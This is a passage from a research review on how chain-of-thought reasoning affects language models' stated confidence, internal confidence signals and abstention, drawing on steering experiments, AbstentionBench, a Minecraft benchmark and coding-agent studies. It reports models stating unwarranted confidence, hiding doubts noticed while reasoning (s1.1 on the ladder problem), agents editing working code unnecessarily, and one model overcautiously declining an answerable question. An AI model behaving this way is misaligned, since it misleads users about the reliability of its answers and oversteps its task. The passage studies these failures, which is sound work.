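Token probabilities became much worse at ranking answers on all four tests. Self-reported confidence improved slightly on MMMU-Pro, a set of expert-level questions, and more clearly on MathVista, but became much less useful on the pet-breed test. For individual questions, reasoning usually raised the token probability of the answer but did not systematically raise self-reported confidence. Agreement improved on every test except pet breeds, which fits the explanation above, since sampling several chains captures uncertainty that a single chain does not show.

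However, self-reported confidence ranked answers less well in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason, than in the ordinary model on all four tests. On MathVista, its ratio was 0.29, compared with 0.47 for the ordinary model without reasoning. Training and reasoning both differ between the two, so the comparison doesn't show which caused the decline.

The study's calibration figures also help explain Mei and colleagues' results. Across four models and four tests, chain-of-thought prompting moved accuracy and the ECE of self-reported confidence in opposite directions in 13 of 16 cases. On OK-VQA, all four models became less accurate and less well calibrated. InternVL3-9B, for example, lost 11 points of accuracy, and its ECE rose by 12. On MathVista, the other three models gained 7 to 10 points of accuracy, and their ECE fell by 9 to 15.

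Changes in accuracy don't explain every change in ECE. Gemma3-4B's ECE on MMMU-Pro fell by 13 points with almost no change in accuracy. InternVL3-9B's ECE on pet breeds rose by 16 points even though the model became slightly more accurate.

### Accuracy, confidence type and task

The results conflict less when the table shows what happened to accuracy and which confidence the researchers read.

| Experiment | Task | Confidence | Accuracy with more reasoning | Effect on confidence |
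|---|---|---|---|---|
| Podolak and Verma | Short factual questions | Stated | Almost level | AUROC much better |
| Podolak and Verma | Mathematics | Stated | Much higher | AUROC better |
| Mei and colleagues | GPQA | Stated | Higher | ECE better |
| Mei and colleagues | SimpleQA | Stated | Slightly higher | ECE worse |
| *The Cost of Reasoning* | MathVista | Probability of "yes" | Higher for three of four models | ECE better for those three |
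| *The Cost of Reasoning* | OK-VQA | Probability of "yes" | Lower for all four models | ECE worse for all four |
| Fu and colleagues | MMLU | Probability of the letter | Higher overall | ECE worse for five of seven models |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Experts' confidence labels | None in its own answer | Slightly higher, then lower | Not measured |

When a model reports its own confidence, accuracy accounts for much of the variation in expected calibration error (ECE). The type of task matters largely because it affects how much reasoning can improve accuracy. Reasoning often helps a model solve a mathematics problem that it would get wrong if it answered immediately, but it seldom helps the model recall an obscure fact.

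Token probabilities, by contrast, can become less informative even when reasoning makes the model more accurate, because the chain of thought raises the probability of the answer it reaches. Evidence that reasoning inflates token probabilities therefore doesn't contradict evidence that it improves stated confidence.

The main remaining conflict is over stated confidence on factual questions. As reasoning got longer, it improved in R1-Distill but became less well calibrated in the models that Mei and colleagues tested on SimpleQA. The two experiments covered different ranges of reasoning length. R1-Distill improved most between no reasoning and a few hundred tokens, whereas o3-mini and Claude already reasoned at the lowest effort setting. One experiment also measured AUROC and the other ECE. Yoon and colleagues' results fit the idea that reasoning improves stated confidence up to a point and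 adds little afterwards, but they come from one model, on easier questions than those in SimpleQA.

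## What experiments inside the model show about stated confidence

Reasoning could give a model evidence about whether its answer is right, or make it more committed to whatever answer it reaches. Either could raise its stated confidence, so researchers have looked for the source of that confidence in the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes for every token. They can read these numbers with a probe, or change them and see whether stated confidence changes too.

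### When the confidence signal forms

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might form an estimate while answering and retrieve it later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* tests these possibilities, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The researchers gave the model a question and its own earlier answer, then a line break, then a request to choose one of ten confidence classes without any reasoning. A language model processes each token using only the text before it, so any confidence signal in the activations at the line break must have formed without the request.

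The researchers first used activation steering, adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs. To get the pattern, they subtracted the average line-break activations for 25 low-confidence answers from the average for 25 high-confidence answers. All 50 answers were correct, so the pattern reflected confidence rather than accuracy. Adding it on other questions raised stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered stated confidence. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering also worked at the last token of the request, but in later layers, as expected if the model retrieves a signal that already exists. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

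To rule out the possibility that the line break simply stores the answer, the researchers swapped activations between questions. Moving line-break activations from a high-confidence question to a low-confidence one raised stated confidence, even though the second question and its answer stayed the same. The reverse swap lowered it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence did not produce these shifts.

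In another test, hiding the answer by replacing its tokens with averages lowered confidence to the lowest class. Restoring the original activation at the line break in one layer recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's activation recovered none.

Finally, researchers blocked the token where the model states its confidence from reading the question and answer directly. This changed the stated figure about 10% of the time, no more than a control did. With a very short request, blocking that token from reading the line break changed the figure about 21% of the time. But this block had no effect with the full list of ten classes, probably because the signal also traveled through the tokens in between.

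Together, these tests are good evidence that Gemma forms a confidence signal before anyone asks for it. The line break may not be the signal's only source, since restoring the activation there recovered only part of the confidence.

### What the signal adds to token probabilities

The researchers also tested whether the signal only reflects the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six summaries of these probabilities, including their average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%. They take this as evidence of a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

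However, the 38% is variation in the confidence Gemma states, not in whether its answers are right. Average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71), so whatever else goes into stated confidence did not make it a better predictor of correctness than token probability.

### A reasoning model's confidence

The only reasoning model in these activation experiments was Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI. It reasoned about trivia questions in responses of up to 1,024 tokens. The researchers then showed it each question with its reasoning and answer, and asked for its confidence.

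Restoring activations at the line break after the answer again recovered confidence, this time after the researchers had hidden the question, the reasoning and the answer. Swapping activations again shifted confidence, mostly upward. Replacing the line-break activations with an average had no effect, although the same change had partly disrupted Gemma's confidence. Probes predicted the eventual stated confidence from activations more accurately as the reasoning progressed, and the last token of the reasoning was about as informative as the line break. These results suggest that the signal exists in several places, which would explain why removing one copy makes little difference.

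Confidence therefore builds up during Magistral's reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show that it becomes more accurate, because the probes predicted stated confidence, not correctness. Magistral also chose "Almost certain" for about 92% of its answers, which left little variation for the probes to predict.

### Confidence and the later choice to commit

Kumaran tested whether stated confidence is an estimate of correctness. In the two-stage experiment described earlier, the request for confidence did not mention the later choice between showing the answer to a user and abstaining. Reasoning models received their reasoning again as input when they made that choice.

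For each model and test, Kumaran calculated

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

The first term measures how well confidence predicts the later choice rather than correctness. In four non-reasoning models on two tests, the difference for stated confidence in ten classes ranged from 0.05 to 0.26, with a median of 0.13. For token probabilities, the median was 0.02.

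The four reasoning models were Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Thinking, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 235B in its thinking mode. Each took four tests, ranging from multiple-choice factual questions to Humanity's Last Exam. Stated confidence predicted the later choice to answer or abstain better than correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test, with a median difference of 0.16. The models still abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones in every combination, by 5 to 26 percentage points.

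Even an ideal estimator would produce a positive difference, so a positive difference alone doesn't count against stated confidence. The one in the earlier example, which gave half its answers 90% confidence and half 30%, had an AUROC of 0.81 for correctness. If it abstained whenever its confidence was 30%, its AUROC for abstention would be 1, and the difference would be 0.19.

Kumaran addresses this problem by removing the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict, then testing what remained. In the non-reasoning models, token probability predicted correctness better than any other available measure. The table gives median AUROCs for the eight combinations of model and test.

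| What remained | Predicting correctness | Predicting abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, after removing what it shares with token probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability, after removing what it shares with stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The remaining part of stated confidence was unrelated to correctness but still predicted the model's choice. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit that is separate from any estimate of correctness.

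A lasting mistake about the answer could also explain these results. Kumaran assumes that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the noise would not predict the later choice. This is true if the noise arises only when the model writes its confidence, but a model could also keep misjudging the answer. For example, a model wrongly convinced that Sydney was Australia's seat of government before Canberra would state high confidence and then show the answer to the user. Errors like this would predict the choice without predicting correctness, which is the pattern in the table. The results are strong evidence that stated confidence and later choices share something unrelated to the truth, but they don't establish whether it is a separate readiness to commit or a lasting mistake about the answer.

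The test is weaker for reasoning models because token probability is a poor guide to correctness after a chain of thought. Kumaran could obtain token probability for only seven of the 16 combinations, and stated confidence was the better guide in four of those seven. Controlling for either measure when testing the other therefore gives less evidence about what the model knows.

Kumaran ran Qwen3 235B on two of the tests both with and without thinking. With thinking, the AUROC of its stated confidence for correctness rose from 0.65 to 0.70 on science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. On SimpleQA's factual questions, the AUROC was 0.56 without thinking and 0.54 with it. The samples are fairly small and the answers differ between modes, but the contrast between problem-solving and factual recall resembles the one in the budget experiments.

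### The later choice in a model's activations

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B, with thinking turned off, using activations recorded just after each answer and before any mention of abstention. The probes had an AUROC of 0.94 for predicting whether the model would later abstain, but only 0.66 for predicting whether its answer was correct. The activation patterns for abstention and correctness were almost unrelated, and answers fell into two fairly distinct groups along the abstention pattern. The smaller group contained about 16% of answers, close to the 15% on which the model later abstained.

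These two scores don't fairly measure what the activations represent, because the model's choice depends on its own processing of the question and answer, while correctness also depends on facts it may never have learned. Activations could therefore predict the choice far better than correctness even if the model estimated correctness as well as it could. Gemma 4's abstention rates are more informative. It abstained on 17% of its wrong answers and 14% of its right ones, so its choices on this test had little to do with whether it was right.

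The AUROC for correctness was 0.53 at the last token of the question, before the model had seen the answer options. Kale's probes did better, also before the model had answered, but they read activations after the model had seen the whole problem and a request to estimate its confidence.

### Changing confidence to change abstention

If an internal confidence signal affects whether a model abstains, changing the signal should change how often the model abstains. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, first posted in March 2026, tests this on four-option factual questions with abstaining added as a fifth option. The researchers steered Gemma 3 27B just before it chose, using the difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence questions.

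| Steering, averaged over layers 30 to 40 | Questions on which Gemma abstained | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest push toward low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| Strongest push toward high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. Steering greatly changed how often the model answered, but only slightly changed how accurate those answers were. If the model could identify the answers most likely to be right, and had kept only those as it became more cautious, accuracy should have risen much more.

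The researchers attribute 67% of the steering effect to a shift in confidence from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a choice. The first figure is less informative than it seems, because they measured confidence by the probability of each option and the model chose the most probable one. A shift in probability away from abstaining is therefore almost the same as abstaining less. They also built the steering pattern by comparing confidence in the best answer with confidence in abstaining. The experiment shows that these activations control the choice, but it is weaker evidence that they represent confidence separately from the choice.

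Other parts of the study avoid this problem by measuring confidence before the models could abstain. In GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, this earlier confidence predicted which questions the model would later decline to answer. Stated confidence helped predict abstention even after accounting for token probability and question difficulty, although it was worse than token probability at identifying correct answers.

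The researchers also told models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold, which they raised in steps from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious: when its calibrated token probability was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of about 46%. Wang and colleagues found that models hardly responded to penalties for wrong answers, but those models had to work out the right threshold from the penalty, whereas GPT-4o was given it. The prompt's wording also mattered. Gemma rarely abstained with GPT-4o's prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the 100% threshold.

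Kumaran's steering experiment on Gemma 4 gives cleaner causal evidence about stated confidence. The steering pattern came from answers with high and low stated confidence, recorded before any mention of abstention. It excluded the part shared with token probability. Steering toward low confidence made the model abstain more often, while steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model seldom abstained anyway.

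None of the models in these steering experiments wrote a chain of thought, so the experiments do not show whether confidence built up over long reasoning controls abstention in the same way.

### Doubt in the wording of long reasoning

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, studied whether the wording of a chain of thought matches the model's internal confidence at each step. They did not ask for a stated probability. Instead, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. If $D_i$ is the decisiveness of step $i$ and $C_i$ is an estimate of internal confidence, the agreement over $n$ steps is

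$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|D_i - C_i|.$$

A hesitant-sounding step with a decisiveness of 0.5 scores 0.6 if internal confidence is 0.9. The researchers scored a whole test by averaging agreement across the range of internal confidence the model used, so that the most common confidence levels would not dominate.

The researchers estimated internal confidence in three ways. The first measured how sharply the model favored its top candidates for each token. The second combined token probabilities with activations and carried confidence forward from earlier steps. For the third, they kept the reasoning up to a given step, had the model continue from there ten times, and counted how many continuations agreed with the original step.

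For two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B, average agreement ranged from 0.66 to 0.78, depending on the method. But the methods often gave different results for the same reasoning. Across whole chains of thought, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the first estimate and only 0.10 with the third. Prompting the models to express their uncertainty faithfully left agreement almost unchanged.

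Gani and colleagues also compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with versions trained on long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows results on SuperGPQA using the second estimate of internal confidence.

| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning-trained | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
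| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning-trained | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

Reasoning training made both models sound much more hesitant, but their internal confidence did not fall to match. Agreement between how confident the models sounded and their internal confidence fell on AIME too, though by less. But training does not always reduce agreement. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had much higher agreement than the standard Qwen3-8B, which also reasons.

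The fall in agreement is weaker evidence of misleading language than it appears. A model trained to write "Wait, maybe I should check" may give those words a high probability because it often writes them, regardless of its confidence in the claim it is checking. The scale of the internal estimates is also partly arbitrary. For the first estimate, the researchers divided the raw score by 8 and capped it at 1, and a different divisor would change the agreement. Correlations depend on the divisor only through the cap. They suggest that wording follows local token probabilities moderately well but is a poor indicator of whether the model would take the same step again.

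These results concern doubts that models express while reasoning, which may not match the confidence they state at the end. Kirichenko and colleagues observed that models can write doubts in their reasoning and then leave them out of the final answer.

### Evidence or commitment

Stated confidence sometimes becomes better at identifying right answers after reasoning, and the best explanation is that reasoning supplies evidence. R1-Distill's AUROC rose with more reasoning even on factual questions where its accuracy barely changed, and Qwen3's rose on MMLU-Pro. If reasoning only strengthened commitment to an answer, confidence would rise without separating right answers from wrong ones any better. The evidence explanation also fits Podolak and Verma's finding that a second model could estimate R1-Distill's uncertainty from its reasoning alone.

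Stronger commitment better explains why o3-mini and Claude, at higher reasoning effort, became more confident in answers that stayed wrong. It could also explain why stated confidence predicts a model's later choices when it only weakly predicts correctness. But Kumaran found that this excess was about the same size in reasoning and non-reasoning models. The comparison involved different models and tests, so it can't rule out an effect of reasoning, but it provides no evidence that reasoning causes the excess.

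Both processes could operate at once. Evidence from a chain of thought may enter the same signal that later determines whether the model keeps its answer, in which case misleading evidence would make the model more committed to a wrong answer. Magistral's growing confidence signal fits either account. A sharper test would be to take sound and flawed chains of thought that reach the same answers, transfer their activations between questions, and check whether stated confidence depends on the quality of the reasoning or on how firmly it reaches its conclusion.

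Researchers can run such tests only on models whose activations they can access. The interventions described here used models with 7 to 31 billion parameters. Three of the four studies have the same first author, Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind, and rely heavily on Google's Gemma models. His behavioral results extend to larger models, but they don't show that those models store or use confidence in the same way. Magistral's responses were about a thousand tokens or fewer, so the findings from it may not apply to models that reason for far longer.

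Stated confidence and token probability are more distinct inside Gemma 4 than inside Gemma 3. In the layers that best predicted abstention, the activation patterns for the two signals had a similarity of about 0.80 in Gemma 3 and 0.35 to 0.48 in Gemma 4, where 1 would mean the same direction. Kumaran could therefore steer the two signals independently in Gemma 4, but not in Gemma 3.

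## Abstention measured with and without reasoning

The steering experiments left out reasoning, but other researchers have measured its effect on abstention by giving models questions they should decline to answer. The largest such test, AbstentionBench, found that reasoning models abstain much less often than non-reasoning models. Later studies found smaller or mixed effects, and one study's result depends on what counts as abstaining.

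### Twenty datasets and six scenarios

Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. They grouped the unanswerable questions into six scenarios.

| Scenario | Why a definite answer is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? |
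| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | What is a TV series' current audience score? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on the person | Who is the most innovative living inventor? |
| Underspecified context | The background lacks a needed detail | A counselor advised Betty and James. Who wants to study science? |
| Underspecified intent | The request itself is unclear | When did "we" last miss the college basketball tournament? |

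The researchers wanted to cover subjects in which reasoning models excel, so they took problems from GSM8K, GPQA and the mathematics parts of MMLU and deleted everything before the final question. They also included an existing set of unanswerable word problems.

A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each response as an abstention or not. Its classifications matched human labels 88% of the time, but the researchers checked this only on responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. The judge also received each dataset's label for whether a model should abstain, with a warning that the label might be wrong. This could have raised every model's recall, though it is less likely to have distorted comparisons between models.

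### Reasoning models abstain less

The main comparison pairs two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. Both reasoning models were trained to imitate a stronger model's chains of thought.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
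| s1.1 32B | 0.80 | 0.43 |

The abstract reports that reasoning training degrades abstention "by 24% on average". This figure is in percentage points, and it averages a 20-point fall in recall in one pair and a 28-point fall in the other. In relative terms, recall fell by 30% and 39%.

Abstention recall also fell on the mathematics and science questions, so the decline isn't limited to subjects that reasoning training leaves out. It isn't simply a side effect of better problem-solving either. In two of the mathematics sets, Llama 3.3 already solved more than 97% of the answerable problems, while R1-Distill solved slightly fewer and had much lower abstention recall.

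The procedure may have exaggerated the decline for s1.1. The researchers allowed the model 4,000 tokens of reasoning, then ended the chain of thought and added the words "Final Answer:" before it responded. This cue encourages a definite answer, and Qwen2.5 did not receive it.

OpenAI's o1 did not show a comparable deficit. Its recall was 0.66, against 0.69 for GPT-4o, and it did better than GPT-4o on some of the false-premise questions. OpenAI has not said how the training of the two models differs, so this is a looser comparison than the other pairs.

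### A ladder problem with missing numbers

One of the shortened mathematics problems asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 meters above the ground. The options, in meters per second, are (A) $12\sqrt{2}$, (B) $6\sqrt{2}$, (C) $4\sqrt{2}$ and (D) $1/(2\sqrt{2})$. The deleted text gave the details needed to choose between them.

Let $L$ be the ladder's length, $x$ the distance from the wall to its foot, and $y$ the height of its top. The ladder, wall and ground form a right triangle, so $x^2 + y^2 = L^2$. Differentiating with respect to time gives $x\,\frac{dx}{dt} + y\,\frac{dy}{dt} = 0$. If the foot slides away from the wall at speed $v$, then at a height of 3 meters the top descends at

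$$-\frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{x}{y}\,v = \frac{\sqrt{L^2 - 9}}{3}\,v.$$

The question gives neither the ladder's length $L$ nor the foot's speed $v$. If the ladder is 9 meters long, the answer is $2\sqrt{2}\,v$. A foot speed of 6 meters per second then gives option A, 3 gives B, 2 gives C, and 1/8 gives D. Every option is possible, so a good response is to ask for the missing numbers.

In its chain of thought, s1.1 wrote that the length was missing and that the user might have forgotten it. It tried several lengths, noted that the question gave no speed either, and began working backward from the options. Assuming that B was correct and the ladder was $3\sqrt{2}$ meters long, it calculated a foot speed of $6\sqrt{2}$ meters per second, which it described as very high. The chain of thought ended soon afterward, and s1.1 answered B without mentioning any of these problems.

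When the judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty, which raised recall. But precision fell, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work. The models voiced doubts even about questions they could answer, so doubt in the reasoning is not always a reason to abstain.

### Training stages, budgets and instructions

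Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3 to find out where in training abstention changes. Tülu 3 is a family of open models whose developers released a version after each training stage. The developers started with a Llama 3.1 base model and first trained it to imitate good responses (supervised fine-tuning). They then trained it on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other (direct preference optimization), and finally used RLVR on mathematics and on instructions where a program can check whether the model followed them.

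| After this stage | 8B accuracy | 8B recall | 70B accuracy | 70B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Preference optimization | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| RLVR | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

RLVR lowered recall by 2 points in the smaller model and 1 point in the larger one. The researchers describe this as a surprising degradation, but it is much smaller than the 20- and 28-point drops in the two reasoning models. RLVR also hardly changed accuracy, so the training may have been too light to show much about the effects of more intensive reinforcement learning.

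In the 8B model, recall on questions with underspecified context had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the training data contained few such questions. Some of the gains in other scenarios may come from familiarity, because Tülu's training data included examples from the CoCoNot dataset, which also supplies questions for the benchmark.

The researchers also capped the reasoning models' thinking at 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. As s1.1 reasoned for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention recall fell on the unanswerable word problems and did not improve on the shortened GSM8K problems. R1-Distill showed a similar trade-off on GPQA and MMLU mathematics. On the two sets of word problems it often stopped before 512 tokens, so raising the limit barely changed how much it reasoned.

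More reasoning effort did not consistently make o1 better or worse at abstaining. Its recall on the shortened GPQA questions was 0.63 at low effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high. On GSM8K it stayed at 0.95 or 0.96, and on MMLU mathematics it fell from 0.71 to 0.68.

Instructions helped more. One system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the question, told models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, to challenge incorrect assumptions, and to choose a multiple-choice option only if the question was complete. Recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models, with no significant loss of precision. This suggests that reasoning models had retained some ability to recognize unanswerable questions but didn't use it by default. However, the prompt closely describes the scenarios in the benchmark, so the result doesn't show that models would recognize a kind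 of unanswerable question that the prompt left out.

### The same models with thinking on and off

AbstentionBench's matched pairs differ in training as well as in reasoning. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) avoided this problem by testing 13 models that can answer with thinking on or off.

The questions concern Minecraft, a video game whose developers keep adding items and creatures. A language model wrote 700 questions from pages of the game's wiki as they stood on March 31, 2025, and 300 from pages created after that date. The 300 count as unanswerable because the tested models should not have learned the facts. To check for leaks, the researchers asked models the 300 questions without access to the wiki. GPT-OSS 120B scored highest, at 19.8%. Its published knowledge cut-off is June 2024, so its correct answers were probably guesses based on older parts of the game.

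The prompt instructed models to state that they did not know an answer if their knowledge didn't contain it. Another model then sorted each response into one of three categories. Its labels matched the majority label of three human annotators on 96% of 70 sampled responses. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the wiki had no page on the item until July 2025.

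| Category | Response about copper horse armor |
|---|---|
| Abstention | Gemma 4 31B wrote that the text it had been given did not contain the answer and listed only other kinds of horse armor |
| Premise denial | Qwen3 32B, with thinking on, wrote that the item was not recognized in the game and would therefore provide 0 points |
| Answer | Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the armor provides 8 points |

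Only the first response counts as a correct abstention. When the models had to rely on memory, turning thinking on lowered the average rate of correct abstention by 14 points, from about 24% to 10%. The drop was statistically significant for eight of the 13 models, and no model improved significantly. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 45.0% to 6.7%, and Qwen3 30B-A3B from 49.0% to 11.4%.

Each model answered the same questions with and without reasoning, so the researchers could track how individual responses changed. The counts below cover 3,404 pairs of responses.

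| Thinking off | Thinking on | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Premise denial | 372 |
| Premise denial | Abstention | 51 |
| Abstention | Answer | 309 |
| Answer | Abstention | 132 |

Thinking removed 681 abstentions, of which 54.6% became premise denials and the rest became answers. It also added 183, for a net loss of 498. Premise denials account for 321 of that net loss, or nearly two-thirds.

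These counts exclude questions on which a model used its whole budget of 16,000 tokens without reaching an answer. The exclusions matter most for the Qwen3.5 family. Only 129 of the 300 pairs remained for its 35-billion-parameter model, and the missing questions may include those on which the model was least certain.

### Whether denying the premise counts as abstaining

Thakur and colleagues also tried a more lenient rule that counts premise denials as correct abstentions. With thinking on, the average rate rose by 1.9 points under this rule, whereas it fell by 14 points under the stricter one. Five models improved significantly and three got worse. Thinking turned more abstentions into answers than answers into abstentions, so the rate could rise only because thinking also turned many answers into premise denials.

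The strict rule measures how often models admit that they don't know. The lenient rule comes closer to measuring how often they avoid treating the unfamiliar item as real and guessing. Thinking made the models worse on the strict measure and left them about the same on the lenient one.

Premise denials arguably deserve some credit. A player who has copper horse armor would see at once that the model's knowledge was out of date, whereas "8 points" looks like a normal answer. The prompt also didn't warn models that the game might contain items newer than their training data, and Thakur and colleagues didn't test whether a warning would reduce denials.

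But the case for the strict rule is stronger. Every item in the benchmark exists, so a response that denies an item exists is false. A model relying on memory can't distinguish an item added after its training from an invented one, so the accurate response in both cases is that the item is unfamiliar. The lenient rule also credits responses that deny the item exists and then give a figure anyway, such as Qwen3 32B's "0 armor points", and a program that used this figure would pass on an error.

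The scoring rule also affects how well this study supports AbstentionBench, whose judge counts a response as an abstention if it points out a mistaken assumption in the question. That makes sense when the assumption really is mistaken, as with Orwell and *Tom Sawyer*, but it makes the benchmark's scoring more like the lenient rule than the strict one. Under the lenient rule, thinking did not reduce abstention about Minecraft, so the two studies agree less than their main results suggest. AbstentionBench found that reasoning models gave more definite answers to unanswerable questions, while the Minecraft study found that thinking made models less likely to admit ignorance.

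Several differences could explain this. Many of AbstentionBench's questions lack a detail that the user could supply, whereas the Minecraft questions are complete but concern facts the model never learned. AbstentionBench also compares models with different training, and it did not ask them to abstain in its main tests.

Models abstained less with thinking on, and without access to the wiki they also seem to have become worse at choosing when to abstain. Averaged over the 13 models, abstention on the 700 answerable questions fell only from about 12% to 8%. Models abstained about 12 points more often on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones with thinking off, but only about 2 points more often with thinking on. This comparison is imperfect because models working from memory don't know the answers to many of the "answerable" questions either, and should abstain on those too.

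### Thinking with retrieved passages

Chatbots often search for relevant documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Thakur and colleagues repeated the comparison after giving models five passages from the older version of the wiki. For the unanswerable questions, these passages often covered related topics but lacked the needed fact. Retrieval raised the average rate of correct abstention across all models and settings from 17.1% to 56.4%, probably because a fact missing from a document is easier to notice than one missing from memory.

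With these passages, thinking had almost no average effect on the 13 models (−0.9 points), but this average hides a split between model families.

| Correct abstention with retrieval | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Six Qwen3 models | 47.7% | 59.3% |
| Seven other models | 61.9% | 50.3% |

With thinking, the Qwen3 models gained 11.6 points on average and the others lost 11.6. Qwen3 8B improved from 35.0% to 63.4%, mostly because thinking turned answers into abstentions. Gemma 4 31B fell from 83.3% to 65.0%, mostly because abstentions became premise denials. The newer Qwen3.5 models also got worse, so the benefit does not extend to all of Alibaba's models. Thakur and colleagues describe the split in these models but do not explain it.

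Fewer abstentions sometimes came with better performance on answerable questions. With retrieval, thinking lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of correct abstention from 87.7% to 73.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions it attempted from 78.7% to 96.0%. Its accuracy on all answerable questions, with abstentions counted as wrong, rose from 56.8% to 69.7%. The model was too cautious with thinking off. For example, it declined to say which creature would scare away a cave spider, even though the first passage stated that cave spiders are afraid of armadillos.

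### Medical exam questions

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested abstention on about 2,000 multiple-choice questions from medical exams. They added an option to abstain, and in one version they also had GPT-4.1-mini delete the fact most needed to answer each question.

Telling models to reason step by step made little difference to accuracy or abstention. In Qwen models with a thinking mode, turning it on reduced abstention slightly but consistently. It also made the models a little more accurate and generally more certain by one of two measures based on the probabilities of the answer options.

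This design was poorly suited to detecting a large effect. The step-by-step prompt asked for an explanation but also told the model it only needed to output the chosen option, so some models may have written little reasoning. The basic prompt stated that one option was correct and asked for the model's best effort, which may have discouraged abstention in every condition.

The models rarely abstained even without thinking, which left little room for abstention to fall. Human annotators reviewed 49 questions with a deleted fact and judged that a clinician would abstain on 38 of them. The Qwen models abstained on only five of those 38, a recall of 13%, and on two of the other 11. Thinking may make the models slightly more likely to answer when they should abstain, but they mostly did so in either mode.

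### Coding agents and bugs that no longer exist

For a coding agent, abstaining means leaving working code alone. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 real bug reports for bugs that had already been correctly fixed. The agents could add tests or documentation, but any other change counted as a failure. Across five models, agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

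GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low reasoning effort, 63.3% at medium, 64.3% at high and 65.8% at extra-high. This upward trend is not statistically significant, and each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points. Elsewhere, the paper gives a rate of 60.5% for the same model and prompt at extra-high effort. It does not explain the 5.3-point gap between the two extra-high figures, which is larger than the 4.3-point difference between low and extra-high effort.

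Changing the instructions had a much larger effect on GPT-5.4 mini.

| Instruction | Code correctly left alone |
|---|---|
| Bug report only | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone if there is nothing to fix | 88.5% |

Asking the agent to investigate first did not help by itself. The agent left working code alone much more often only when the instructions presented doing nothing as a valid outcome. Gloaguen and colleagues also found that agents sometimes edited the code even after finding that the bug was gone. Similarly, s1.1 identified that the ladder problem was missing information but gave a definite answer anyway.

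The improved instructions did not make the agent better at telling working code from broken code. In another experiment with 150 tasks, the researchers applied a faulty repair, so the code still needed fixing. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code unchanged in 77.3% of these cases when given only the bug report, and in 93.6% when told that it could leave the code unchanged. It was more likely to leave broken code alone than working code, although the two sets of tasks differ. The effort experiment used only code that was already fixed, so even a clear increase in inaction could have reflected greater caution rather than better judgment.

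### Frontier models at different effort levels

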